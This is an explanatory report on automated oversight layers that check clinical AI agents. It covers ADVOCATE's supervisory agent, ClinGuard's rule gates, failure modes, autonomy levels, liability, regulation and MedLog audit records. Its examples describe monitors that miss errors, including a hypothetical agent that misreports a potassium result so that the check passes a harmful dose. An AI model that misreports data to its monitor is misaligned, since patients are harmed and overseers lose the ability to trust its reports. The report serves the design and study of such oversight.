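# When an AI Oversight Layer in Clinical Care Fails: Audit Records, Escalation and Human Override

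## What an AI oversight layer does in clinical care and how it fails

An AI oversight layer is an automated system that checks the outputs or actions of another clinical AI system, called the supervised system, and can pass, change, block or refer them. In most current designs, the supervised system is an agent, which is software that runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, and can take actions such as drafting an order, sending a referral or changing a prescription. The oversight layer checks the agent's proposals before they affect the patient. For example, if an agent proposes doubling a heart-failure patient's dose of water tablets, the layer compares the proposal with the parts of the patient's record it can read and determines, usually within seconds, whether the change goes ahead.

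Health systems already have two safeguards for AI outputs. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "human-in-the-loop", where a clinician reads each output before anyone uses it, from "human-on-the-loop", where the AI acts first and staff review selected cases afterwards. An oversight layer differs from both because it checks the outputs first and the clinician sees only those it refers.

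The argument for handing that reading to an oversight layer is that people do it poorly at high volume. An October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, calls a nominal human check insufficient when clinicians cannot reliably detect the errors, have no time to question the outputs, or face too many of them. The record of a human check can also be ambiguous. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a clinician may barely edit a draft because it was accurate or because they barely read it.

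The second safeguard is performance monitoring. Analysts track a system's accuracy over weeks or months to detect drift, a change in performance as patients, practice or data change. Monitoring can show that a model has become worse at predicting sepsis since the spring, but it cannot stop a single wrong dose, and a system with an excellent monthly average can still injure a patient. The two designs described below both include some monitoring of averages, but they are oversight layers because they judge individual cases before the action takes effect.

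### ADVOCATE's supervisory agent

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds medical technology, launched the ADVOCATE programme in January 2026. The programme funds two software agents, a clinical agent for people with heart failure and a supervisory agent that monitors it. According to ARPA-H's programme page, *ADVOCATE*, the clinical agent should be able to adjust medications, appointments, diet and exercise on its own.

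ARPA-H's call for bids, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), requires the supervisory agent to read what the patient tells the clinical agent and what the clinical agent replies. The supervisory agent must estimate how urgent the case is, how accurate and certain the clinical agent's reasoning is, and what harm could come from acting or doing nothing. It then either lets the output proceed or routes it to a clinician. It can also force the clinical agent into a restricted "safe mode".

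ARPA-H wants to "get past the current paradigm" of providers approving outputs one by one, and it told bidders in its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that it prefers more automation in both agents. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, and an agent that waits for a cardiologist's signature does little for patients there. The call for bids still expects participating health systems to require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations, but in ordinary cases only a machine would check the output before it reached the patient. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that autonomous cardiovascular care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns. In the same article, the programme manager, cardiologist Haider Warraich, describes the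 supervisory agent as the more difficult half of the project.

The plan runs for 39 months. Teams spend the first 12 months building prototypes, which an outside evaluator tests on synthetic patients, and the next 12 connecting the software to hospital record systems. ARPA-H can drop teams at the end of either stage. In the last 15 months, health systems randomly assign patients to the clinical agent or to usual care, with the supervisory agent running alongside. ARPA-H had named the teams by September 2026, so these studies would begin in 2028 at the earliest, and until then the supervisory agent is a funded specification with numerical accuracy targets.

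Stanford University is building it. ARPA-H describes a pipeline of three stages, each using more computing power than the one before:

1. An outlier filter looks for outputs that depart from the usual pattern.
2. A rule-based screen compares outputs with explicit rules.
3. An auditing agent researches the output in depth.

The pipeline is meant to give a reason for its judgement on each claim, in a form that people can inspect. ARPA-H has not published the rule that determines which outputs pass from one stage to the next. If ordinary-looking outputs leave the pipeline at the first filter, the auditing agent never checks errors that look ordinary, such as a plausible but wrong laboratory value. ARPA-H also funded three teams for the clinical agent but only one for the supervisory agent, so the programme has no second supervisory design to compare with Stanford's.

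### ClinGuard's gates and verdicts

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, October 2026) presents a framework from Duke University that relies mainly on fixed rules. The paper applies it to coordination work, above all the discharge of hospital patients to skilled nursing facilities, but also referrals and prior authorisations. An LLM agent assembles the paperwork and proposes each step, but cannot carry out any step itself. A separate component, the sentinel, examines every proposal that would change something.

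The sentinel puts each proposal through five gates in a fixed order:

1. **Scope, privacy and permissions.** Is the agent allowed to take this kind of step for this patient, using these data?
2. **Evidence.** Does every claim in the proposal point to a source, such as an entry in the record?
3. **Pathway and policy.** Has the hospital met the prerequisites that its own rules and the insurer's rules impose, and does any rule forbid the step?
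4. **Completeness and consistency.** Does the proposal contain everything needed to carry it out, and do its parts agree with one another?
5. **Risk and accountability.** How risky is the step, which person owns it, and who has to sign?

The check stops at the first gate the proposal fails. A proposal that clears all five gets the verdict *approve*, and the software carries out the step with the minimum permissions it needs. *Revise* sends the proposal back with an instruction to fix a specific defect. *Veto* blocks a step the rules prohibit. *Escalate* passes the case to a person. A veto normally comes with an escalation, so that someone learns of the block.

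In an example from Wu and colleagues, a doctor orders a discharge to a nursing facility, and the agent proposes to send the referral packet. Hospital policy requires a completed preadmission screening form first, but the record does not contain one, so the proposal fails at the third gate. The verdict is "revise", with instructions to obtain the form, attach it and resubmit. The system also drafts a task so that staff know the form is missing.

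Some rules need a clinical judgement, and for these the sentinel uses measurements in preference to free text. Haemodynamic instability (a failing circulation) counts as present if, among other signs, mean arterial pressure stays below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. Where the record holds only free text, a small language tool may suggest an answer with a confidence score. If the score is below the default threshold of 0.9, the sentinel treats the answer as unknown, and an unknown answer can never produce an approval. Nobody has yet calibrated this threshold on a hospital's own data.

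Fixed rules are attractive because they give the same verdict every time for the same proposal, record and rule versions, but they catch only the problems someone thought to write a rule for. ClinGuard offers no clinical advice, so a referral with flawless paperwork could pass all five gates even if the patient would have done better at home. ADVOCATE's supervisory agent is also meant to judge the clinical quality of a recommendation, which is harder and less predictable.

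ClinGuard has not run in live care. Its developers, three of whom have a patent application pending on the methods, tested it on synthetic patients and stored hospital records. In tests with deliberately inserted faults, it sent back or blocked every proposal, partly because the stored records lacked the screening forms and insurance details that the rules require. Its approval path is therefore untested. A trial at Duke is planned, starting in shadow mode, in which the system runs on real cases without affecting care.

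Amazon describes a similar system in live use. It says its Health AI assistant, which answers patients' questions and helps with prescription renewals, includes "auditor agents" that review conversations in real time and "sentinel agents" that watch the system, with routes to human providers. In Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*, Andrew Diamond, chief medical officer of Amazon's One Medical clinics, said that automated evaluation covers every interaction and only a fraction are passed to clinicians. Neither account gives an error rate for the auditors or makes clear whether an auditor can hold back a reply before the patient reads it. The accounts show that this kind of checking is used outside the laboratory, but they provide little evidence of how well it works.

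### Three kinds of failure

**A missed detection** is an unsafe or wrong output that the oversight layer lets through. Suppose a patient's potassium is 5.8, which is dangerously high, but the agent misreports it as 3.8 and proposes a larger dose of spironolactone, a heart-failure drug that raises potassium further. The proposal is consistent with the misreported value, so a layer that checks the proposal without checking the original laboratory result will pass it.

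*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested how well six LLMs could detect errors made by clinical agents. It took correct runs from a benchmark and inserted errors of eight kinds to make 416 faulty runs. Wrongly reported clinical values were the hardest errors to detect. Showing the judges what the record system had returned improved their ability to tell faulty runs from correct ones by 0.39, on a measure that reached 0.75 with full information. Showing them the agent's reasoning brought no overall gain and made them worse at spotting wrong values. An oversight layer therefore needs its own access to the evidence, because the supervised system's explanation is a poor substitute.

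An oversight layer can also miss errors because it resembles the system it checks. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that when a clinician uses an LLM as a second reader, the LLM improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases as the clinician for the same reasons. The argument applies at least as strongly to two language models that may have learned from much the same text. Partly for this reason, ARPA-H requires separate development and training for its two ADVOCATE agents, so that the supervisor does not simply agree with the agent it supervises. Agents built by separate teams can still miss the same errors, though, and both ADVOCATE agents may start from existing general-purpose models.

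**A false flag** is a sound output that the layer blocks or refers as unsafe. In the nursing-facility discharge, this would happen if the screening form did exist, but only as a faxed scan that the software could not read. The layer would report the form missing and hold the packet, and the patient would spend another night in a hospital bed. One such delay is a nuisance, but frequent false flags produce alert fatigue, in which staff receive so many needless warnings that they stop attending to the real ones.

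**An ineffective intervention** is a correct flag that does not prevent harm because it comes too late, reaches nobody, is ignored or leads to the wrong correction. For example, an agent tells a patient with worsening breathlessness to wait for next week's appointment. The layer correctly refers the conversation to a nurse on Friday evening, but nobody opens the referral inbox until Monday, and by then the patient is in intensive care.

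### Who notices each failure

A false flag normally goes to a nurse or case manager, who can open the record, find the scanned form and see that the layer was wrong. But some flags go back to the supervised system instead. When ClinGuard returns a *revise* verdict that the agent can satisfy by itself, the agent may change a sound proposal to suit a mistaken rule, and no person has to review the exchange.

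When the oversight layer misses an unsafe output, it raises no alarm, and the log entry looks the same as one for a correct pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of LLMs that grade other models' medical outputs, treats these errors as especially important in safety-critical settings because the unsafe output goes forward without human review. People discover the error when the patient is harmed, when a later clinician happens to notice it, or when someone deliberately rechecks cases that the layer passed.

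The log of an ineffective intervention is incomplete and misleading. In the Friday evening case, it shows a dangerous reply and a correct referral, so anyone counting correct flags would record a success. Only someone who follows the patient through the weekend would find the failure.

Staff complain about false flags because they deal with them every day, but not about the errors that everyone missed. A hospital may respond by making the layer less strict, which lets more unsafe outputs through. Under ClinGuard's design, a rule that staff override too often has its threshold loosened first in shadow mode, and returns to use only after clinicians have reviewed a sample of cases. This safeguard has also not yet been tested on a working ward.

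### The terms for measuring performance

*Sensitivity* is the share of unsafe outputs that the layer flags, so a layer with low sensitivity misses many of them. *Specificity* is the share of sound outputs that it passes, so a layer with low specificity raises many false flags. Raising one tends to lower the other. For example, a layer that flags every output has perfect sensitivity but is useless because its flags don't distinguish unsafe outputs from sound ones.

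Clinicians who receive the flags experience a third quantity, *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on the supervised agent as well as on the layer. If the agent improves, there are fewer real errors to flag, but sound outputs still produce false flags at the same rate. A larger share of the flags will then be wrong, even though the layer has not changed. Staff can estimate positive predictive value by checking the flags they receive. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because somebody has to look for errors in the cases the layer passed.

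None of these terms covers what happens after a flag. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested an LLM system that looked for problems in the medication of real British general-practice patients. The system detected whether a patient had a problem with 100% sensitivity and 83.1% specificity, but it identified all the issues and the right interventions in only 46.9% of patients. It reviewed prescriptions, not another AI's output, so the figures do not carry over directly to an oversight layer. Still, a layer with the same profile would reliably flag problems but often give the clinician incomplete or mistaken advice on what to do about them.

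How much damage that does depends on the clinician, especially on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. A doctor may trust a doubtful recommendation because the layer passed it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* warns of this false reassurance when automated judges are too favourable. A doctor may also accept a false flag and withhold a treatment that the patient needed. But people can also be wrong when they disagree with the machine. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI models and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records, and nearly half of the discrepancies were due to human error. A clinician's override is therefore weak evidence of a false flag until another reviewer has looked at the case.

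## Deciding before deployment who answers for what

A hospital that installs a clinical agent and a layer to check it needs to decide before launch which actions the software may take without a person's approval and who is responsible for each part of the arrangement. If the hospital leaves either question open, staff will face it during an incident, when they have little time to answer it.

### How much the software may do on its own

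*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale of autonomy for clinical AI. The table applies the scale to one medication change, raising a heart-failure patient's furosemide (a water tablet) from 40 mg to 80 mg a day after rapid weight gain.

| Level | Name | What happens to the furosemide dose |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software shows the doctor the weight chart and the relevant guideline. |
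| A1 | Advisory decision support | The software recommends 80 mg. The doctor decides and writes the order herself. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software prepares the order. Nothing reaches the pharmacy until the doctor approves it for this patient. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software changes the dose itself, within limits that the hospital set in advance. Nobody approves the individual change. |
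| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software manages the dose over months, decides when to raise or lower it, and adapts its plan as the patient responds. |

A level describes one task and one action in a particular workflow, so a single product can have several levels. The same agent might work at A3 for furosemide and at A1 for blood thinners. Liu and Liu assign the level by asking who has the authority to carry out the action and whether a person authorises each case.

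Liu and Liu treat two steps on the scale as decisive. The first, between A1 and A2, is the *action-enablement boundary*. At A1 the doctor has to open the prescribing screen and enter the dose, which gives her a moment to notice that the patient's blood pressure is already low. At A2 the order is ready and may need only a click. Liu and Liu therefore require explicit, informed authorisation of each case before the software releases the order. A doctor who approves forty prepared orders in one batch without reading them does not meet this requirement for any of them.

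The second step, between A2 and A3, is the *delegation boundary*. Beyond it, people approve the limits in advance and the software acts within them. The patient's safety then depends on how well the hospital chose those limits and on any automatic checks that run before the software acts.

An oversight layer is one of those checks, and adding it does not return an action to A2, because a person must authorise actions at A2. If ADVOCATE's supervisory agent passes a dose change and the clinical agent carries it out, the change is an A3 action, however thorough the check. The same is true of a referral packet that ClinGuard approves and sends without a signature. A hospital that counts the layer's approval as human authorisation will rate its system as less autonomous than it is.

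The layer's own actions need a level too. If it blocks the furosemide increase at ten in the evening and a nurse reads the referral at seven the next morning, the software has withheld a treatment for nine hours without a person's approval. Blocking can be unsafe even though it looks cautious, depending on the treatment and how long the block lasts.

Most clinical agents have so far stayed below the delegation boundary. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study of 20 developers, implementers and users, describes agents promoted as autonomous that in practice work under near-total human oversight. But crossing the boundary may take only a change of settings. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a governance guide for academic medical centres, describes inbox tools that draft replies to patients and, in some configurations, send them. Delegation can also apply to diagnosis.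 *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) examines a workflow for prostate scans in which the AI's confident negative results become the final diagnosis and radiologists read only the remaining scans.

Utah, which has let an AI system renew prescriptions, is considering a similar line in law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that the state published in November 2026 for its 2027 session. The draft has three classes:

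- An *assistive* system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides.
- A *directive* system acts first and leaves the provider's review for later, but it has to follow a written protocol with prior approval.
- An *integrated autonomous* system makes diagnoses, gives treatment or writes prescriptions with no meaningful review by a clinician.

A review counts as meaningful only if a licensed clinician judges the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. A check by a second AI system would not meet that definition. The draft has no bill number yet, and the state has asked for comments.

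### Writing the permissions down

Liu and Liu propose that hospitals record these choices in an *automation scope of practice*. The term comes from professional licensing, where a scope of practice sets out what a nurse or pharmacist may do. For software, the document lists what each system may do and under which conditions. An entry for furosemide at A3 might look like this, with figures that illustrate the form and are not dosing advice:

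- **Permitted action:** change the daily dose by up to 40 mg, to a maximum of 80 mg.
- **Patients:** adults with heart failure whose cardiologist has enrolled them, excluding anyone on dialysis.
- **Conditions:** potassium and kidney results from the past seven days are within set limits, the laboratory connection works, and the oversight layer is running.
- **If a condition fails:** the agent prepares the order for a doctor to sign, which returns the action to A2.

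The last entry follows Liu and Liu's proposal that software should withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that support it fail. Without such an entry, an agent might keep changing doses after the oversight layer crashed. Liu and Liu pair the document with an *autonomy safety case*, which sets out the evidence from this deployment that justifies the permission, and the risks that remain.

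*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* offers a procedure for drawing up such a document:

1. Divide the workflow into separate tasks, such as summarising a record or reviewing medication.
2. Give each task a provisional tier, based on its clinical risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the output and how much it depends on a physician's judgement.
3. Check for features that call for closer review, such as severe or irreversible harm or conflicting evidence.
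4. Name who may act on the output, who must supervise and when the case needs a second review.

The tiers in this procedure do not match Liu and Liu's levels. Tier 0 covers tasks reserved for physicians because the stakes are too high, whereas A0 describes software that only supplies information. A hospital that borrows from both schemes should rename one of them.

Liu and Liu's paper is a viewpoint, and its examples show how to classify a system but not that any system is safe at its level. They call for independent studies of whether different people would assign the same level, how much work the documents take and how care changes. They also regard greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital may reasonably stay at A1 or A2. ARPA-H, by contrast, prefers more automation because cardiologists are in short supply. That shortage is a good reason to test A3 where patients have no cardiologist,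 but a weaker reason where a doctor could sign the order within the hour.

### An owner for each part

*To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) summarises the AMA's earlier advice to health systems. The advice starts with senior leaders, such as the chief medical officer and the general counsel, who set the direction and delegate the work. Advisory councils review the tools, and front-line specialists help adapt them to their own fields. This structure suits decisions about which systems to buy and on what terms, but responding to a failure at three in the morning also requires one person with the authority to act.

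The table gives one workable allocation. Titles differ between hospitals, but each row needs a named person and a deputy.

| Part | Owner | Gap if the row is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised system | Medical director of the service that uses it | Nobody retests the agent after a vendor update, and staff assume the layer will catch new errors. |
| Oversight layer | Chief medical information officer | Nobody rechecks the cases it passed, so missed detections surface only through harm. |
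| Rules and thresholds | Physician who chairs the clinical safety committee, with a pharmacist | The vendor's default settings stay in place, or technical staff loosen them after complaints. |
| Escalation queue | Nurse manager on duty, named for each shift | Correct flags wait unread. |
| Final clinical decision | Treating clinician at A0 to A2; at A3 and A4, the physician who signed the scope of practice | The clinician thinks the software decided, and the vendor thinks the clinician did. |
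| Off switch | Senior physician on call, at all hours | Staff who see the danger have to search for someone with the authority to stop the system. |

The supervised system and the oversight layer have different owners because the owners' interests can conflict. The head of a heart-failure service wants the agent to get through its work, and every referral from the layer slows it down. If the same person also runs the layer, the easiest way to speed up the service is to loosen the check. A similar conflict arises when one company sells both products, because each missed detection the layer reports is also a defect in the company's agent.

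Rules and thresholds need their own row because changing a setting can be a clinical decision. For example, the layer might refer any dose increase when potassium is above 5.0, and nurses might complain that most of these flags are unnecessary. A technician can raise the limit to 5.5 in a minute, but the change exposes some patients to a dangerous rise in potassium. A physician and a pharmacist should weigh that risk, and their names should appear beside the new limit.

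The owner of the final clinical decision is hardest to name at A3, where no clinician sees the individual change. Under ARPA-H's plan, a patient's doctor "prescribes" the heart agent, and the health organisation that controls it decides what it may do. If the agent then makes a harmful dose change, the doctor can say that she prescribed an approved tool, and the organisation can say that she chose it for this patient. The table assigns responsibility for the individual change to the physician who signed the scope of practice, because that person decided that no one needed to review it. The treating doctor still answers for enrolling a suitable patient and for acting on what she later learns.

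A hospital can test its table by working through an imagined failure. Suppose the laboratory changes how it reports potassium, so the layer can no longer read the result and treats the missing value as normal. The owner of the layer should have a test that detects this. The owner of the rules should have specified that a missing value never counts as normal. If the agent has already raised several doses, the physician on call should be able to stop it, and the treating clinicians need to know which patients to contact. If two people claim the same step, or nobody does, the hospital has found a problem in the table before a patient was harmed.

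These roles may also lapse after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for ongoing clinician oversight once the system was in use. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist covering design through maintenance. The review doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes when software goes live, because a hospital may have had a monitoring committee that the published study never mentioned. Still, the lack of any such report in all 12 studies suggests that researchers, at least, have not treated oversight after launch as something they need to describe.

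### How the American Medical Association divides responsibility

The owner table covers people inside the hospital. It does not settle how much the software's developer should answer for, a central issue in two frameworks that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, published in October 2026.

The first concerns the governance of agents. According to Bruce's *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (2026), its principle is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. This fits Liu and Liu's safety case, in which a system moves up a level only when evidence from its own deployment supports the move.

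The second framework, which the AMA issued at the end of the month, deals with harm. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the framework gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The AMA objects to treating physicians as the barrier between clinical AI and patient harm because they do not train the model and often do not choose or configure it.

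The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, as Bruce reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026). Under such a clause, one party to a contract agrees to cover another's losses. A hospital that signs one in the vendor's favour may have to pay for a defect in software it could not inspect. Whoever completes the owner table should therefore read the contract first, because it can undo the table's allocation of responsibility.

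If an agent misreports a potassium of 5.8 as 3.8 and the oversight layer passes the resulting dose increase, a three-way split would make the developer answer for the misreading and the hospital for installing a layer that could not see the original laboratory result. The physician's share depends on the level of autonomy. At A2 she signed the order and could have opened the result, so she carries some responsibility, although less if the hospital gave her forty orders to sign in ten minutes. At A3 she never saw the order, so the AMA's argument from control is strongest.

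In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*. The AMA represents physicians, the group these laws would protect. A legal shield also has drawbacks that dividing responsibility does not. An injured patient may have nobody to claim from unless the law makes the developer or the hospital pay instead. A fully protected physician would also have less reason to question a doubtful output at A2, where her review is supposed to be the safeguard.

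Other bodies place more responsibility on the companies. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license and discipline US doctors, wants tighter accountability for AI tools that deliver medical services themselves, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. Landi (2026), in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, notes that the recommendations could significantly affect companies building such tools, but only if individual state boards adopt them. According to Nonalgorithmic, Utah's draft would hold the company behind the system responsible as a provider, with no protection from malpractice claims. This is compatible with the AMA's view of developers and would give patients someone to hold responsible when no physician reviewed the output.

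### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. In clinical care the deployer is usually the hospital. Shojaei and colleagues explain that an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or part of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Software that changes prescriptions would very probably be high-risk.

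Article 14 sets out the provider's duties. It must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs of malfunction;
- stay alert to automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
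- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar control.

The provider builds some of these measures into the product and may leave others for the hospital to put in place.

Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, *The EU AI Act*, 2026) and to give them the support they need. The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs that it controls, and suspend use and inform the provider if it suspects a serious risk. Breaches of the duties for high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

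The Act requires oversight by natural persons, so an oversight layer cannot meet the duty on its own. It can select which cases people see and show them the evidence, but a hospital that installed a layer and assigned nobody to oversee the agent would be in breach of Article 26. If the layer is a medical device that needs outside assessment, it may itself be a high-risk system, which would then need its own human overseers. A hospital can use the rows for the escalation queue and the off switch to assign these people.

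The row for rules and thresholds raises a harder legal question because, under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A hospital probably avoids those duties if it adjusts a threshold within a range the provider planned for, but it may take them on if it rewrites the layer's rules. Shojaei and colleagues list system modification and human oversight among the areas where official guidance remains limited. They also found that EU device law, which hospitals and manufacturers know better, contains little on human oversight, so an existing device-compliance programme is unlikely to cover it.

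Published guidance often gives the wrong starting date for these duties. The original Act set August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices, but the EU amended it in 2026 to allow more time. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for this change put the latest dates at December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Dennstädt and colleagues still give August 2026 as the deadline, so a hospital should take its date from the amended law. The extra time may be useful, because only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act in an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite.

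### The status of an oversight layer in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of Article 14 that covers clinical AI as a whole. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and whether an oversight layer counts depends on what it does. US law exempts some software that supports a clinician's decision, provided, among other conditions, that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A layer that shows a doctor a warning with its reasons might qualify for this exemption. A layer that blocks or changes an order by itself is much less likely to qualify, because it acts before any clinician has reviewed the reasons. A layer that checks whether forms are complete, as ClinGuard does for discharges, may count as administrative software and fall outside device law.

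Software that is not a medical device falls outside the FDA's authority. The Minnesota Medical Association (MMA) notes in its 2026 task force report that no national policy guides the development and adoption of such AI, even when it has clinical uses. Other federal agencies have some authority over it, but the MMA considers their powers inadequate.

Under ADVOCATE, ARPA-H requires developers to design the heart agent as a medical device and to seek FDA authorisation to market it. The programme aims to have the supervisory agent qualified as a *Medical Device Development Tool* instead. The FDA uses this category for methods that help companies develop and evaluate devices, such as a questionnaire that measures symptoms or a computer model that replaces a laboratory test. Once the FDA has qualified a tool for a stated purpose, companies can use it for that purpose without having to prove its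 validity again.

Qualification would be valuable if supervisory agents are to become common. A company with a new diabetes agent could use the qualified supervisor to measure that agent's errors, by a method the FDA would already accept. But qualification is not permission to sell a device or use it to treat patients. ADVOCATE's supervisory agent is also meant to hold back outputs and force the heart agent into safe mode during live care. Those functions go beyond measurement, and qualifying the supervisor as a tool would not by itself settle whether they need separate authorisation.

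Accreditation fills part of the gap. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-led group that develops standards for medical AI, published joint guidance on responsible use in September 2025. It is voluntary and asks hospitals for seven things:

1. policies and a governance structure for AI;
2. privacy protection and openness with patients;
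3. data security;
4. continuing quality monitoring after deployment;
5. voluntary, confidential reporting of AI safety events;
6. assessment of risk and bias;
7. staff education and training.

The governance and monitoring elements are the most relevant to the owner table, and a hospital would need to apply them to the layer as well as the agent. If it monitored only the agent, it could not measure how often the layer misses an error. The guidance leaves each hospital to assign individual roles, so a hospital could have a governance committee and a monitoring plan but nobody responsible for the escalation queue on a Saturday night.

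## Keeping a record that can reconstruct each decision

Suppose a heart-failure patient arrives in the emergency department with a dangerously high potassium level. Three days earlier a clinical agent raised her dose of spironolactone, and the oversight layer let the change through. Whoever investigates needs to answer five questions about a few seconds of computing:

1. What information did each system have at that moment?
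2. Which versions of the models, rules and thresholds were running?
3. What did the agent propose, and what verdict did the layer return?
4. Who saw the proposal or the verdict, and when?
5. What happened next, to the order and to the patient?

The investigator cannot get the answers by running the systems again. The patient's record has changed, the vendor may have updated the model, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The hospital therefore has to record events as they happen in an *audit log*, a time-stamped record of what each system received, produced and did, and of what people did in response. The entry for a single case is its *decision record*.

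### Why the health record's own log is not enough

Electronic health records keep audit logs of who opened a chart, when, and what they changed. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) points out that these logs do not capture the use of AI models. In the spironolactone case, the ordinary log might show that the agent's account opened the chart at 9:14, read the laboratory results and entered an order a few seconds later. It would not show how the agent interpreted the potassium result. If the oversight layer runs outside the record system, the log might contain no trace of it.

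The ordinary log still helps with the fourth question. If the layer refers a case on Friday evening, the health record's log can show that a nurse first opened the referral at 7:40 on Monday. But the hospital needs a way to link that entry to the AI's output.

The log should include the outputs the layer passes as well as those it flags, even though flags are fewer and staff have to act on them. A log of flags alone would omit every error the layer missed, because the layer passes those outputs. Investigators would also be unable to tell whether the layer had passed an output or had crashed and never received it. Reviewers also need passed cases to recheck when they estimate how many errors the layer misses. ClinGuard is therefore designed to log every verdict, including approvals, and does not let individual units turn this off.

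### MedLog's nine fields

MedLog, the format that Noori and colleagues propose, borrows its approach from syslog, a protocol that collects event messages from many computers in one place. Each time an AI model runs, MedLog creates one record with nine fields:

1. **Header:** the time, the server, a unique event number and the version of MedLog in use.
2. **Model instance:** the model and its version, with links to documents on its training and known limits.
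3. **User identity:** the person or software that called the model. If software made the call, the record should also name the person who started the chain, where possible.
4. **Target identity:** the patient, insurance claim or other subject of the output.
5. **Inputs:** the data and instructions the model received. For a large file, such as a scan, a stable reference is enough.
6. **Internal artifacts:** optional material from inside the run, such as retrieved documents, confidence estimates, messages between agents or written reasoning.
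7. **Outputs:** what the model produced for patients or clinicians, including any score that determines whether a person reviews the case.
8. **Outcomes:** what clinicians did and what happened to the patient.
9. **User feedback:** ratings and comments.

The software builds a record from several messages. It sends the first when the model starts running, so even a run that crashes leaves a trace. Later messages carry the same event number and add the output, then perhaps a laboratory result from the following week. The software sends the messages through a write-only channel, so it can add to the log but cannot read it.

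Two more identifiers connect records. A *run identifier* groups all the events in one episode, and a *parent identifier* points to the event that triggered the current one. An oversight layer needs both because its check is a separate event, with its own inputs and version, and so gets its own record. The parent identifier links the verdict to the exact proposal that was checked. If the agent proposes a dose, receives a *revise* verdict and tries again twice within a minute, an investigator can still match each verdict to the right attempt.

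MedLog's specification covers exchanges between AI systems, but none of its pilots logged an oversight layer. Noori and colleagues leave the logging of agents to future work, so the example below is hypothetical.

### Two linked records for one dose change

The clinical agent here works at level A3, so it can change the dose within set limits without human approval. The names, numbers and doses are invented.

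| Field | Record of the clinical agent | Record of the oversight layer |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event 4101, run 880, 09:14:02 | Event 4102, run 880, parent event 4101, 09:14:09 |
| Model instance | Heart agent, version 3.2 | Oversight layer, version 1.7, rule set 12, potassium limit 5.0 |
| User identity | Scheduled morning review; Dr Okafor enrolled the patient | Heart agent, version 3.2 |
| Target identity | Patient 2207 | Patient 2207 |
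| Inputs | Laboratory potassium 5.8 at 07:50; weight up 2 kg; spironolactone 25 mg a day | The agent's proposal and its summary of the patient's record |
| Internal artifacts | Working note: potassium normal | Potassium rule satisfied, using the value 3.8 |
| Outputs | Potassium 3.8; raise spironolactone to 50 mg a day | Pass; no referral |
| Outcomes (added later) | Order released at 09:14:11; patient admitted three days later with potassium 6.7 | No person opened the proposal before release |
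| User feedback (added later) | Emergency doctor marks the change as unsafe | Reviewer marks the pass as a missed detection |

The inputs row shows where the failure occurred. The agent received the correct laboratory potassium value, 5.8, so the laboratory and its data connection were working. The agent then reported 3.8 in its summary, and the layer's potassium rule used that number. The layer needs the original laboratory result. A stricter limit would not have helped, because 3.8 would also pass a limit of 4.5.

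If the hospital had stored only the outputs, the investigator would have found a reasonable-looking proposal and a matching pass. The outcomes row also needs care, because the potassium rose after the dose increased but the patient's kidneys might have been failing anyway. Noori and colleagues suggest recording how strong each link is, since a clinician's statement that the drug caused the rise is better evidence than timing alone.

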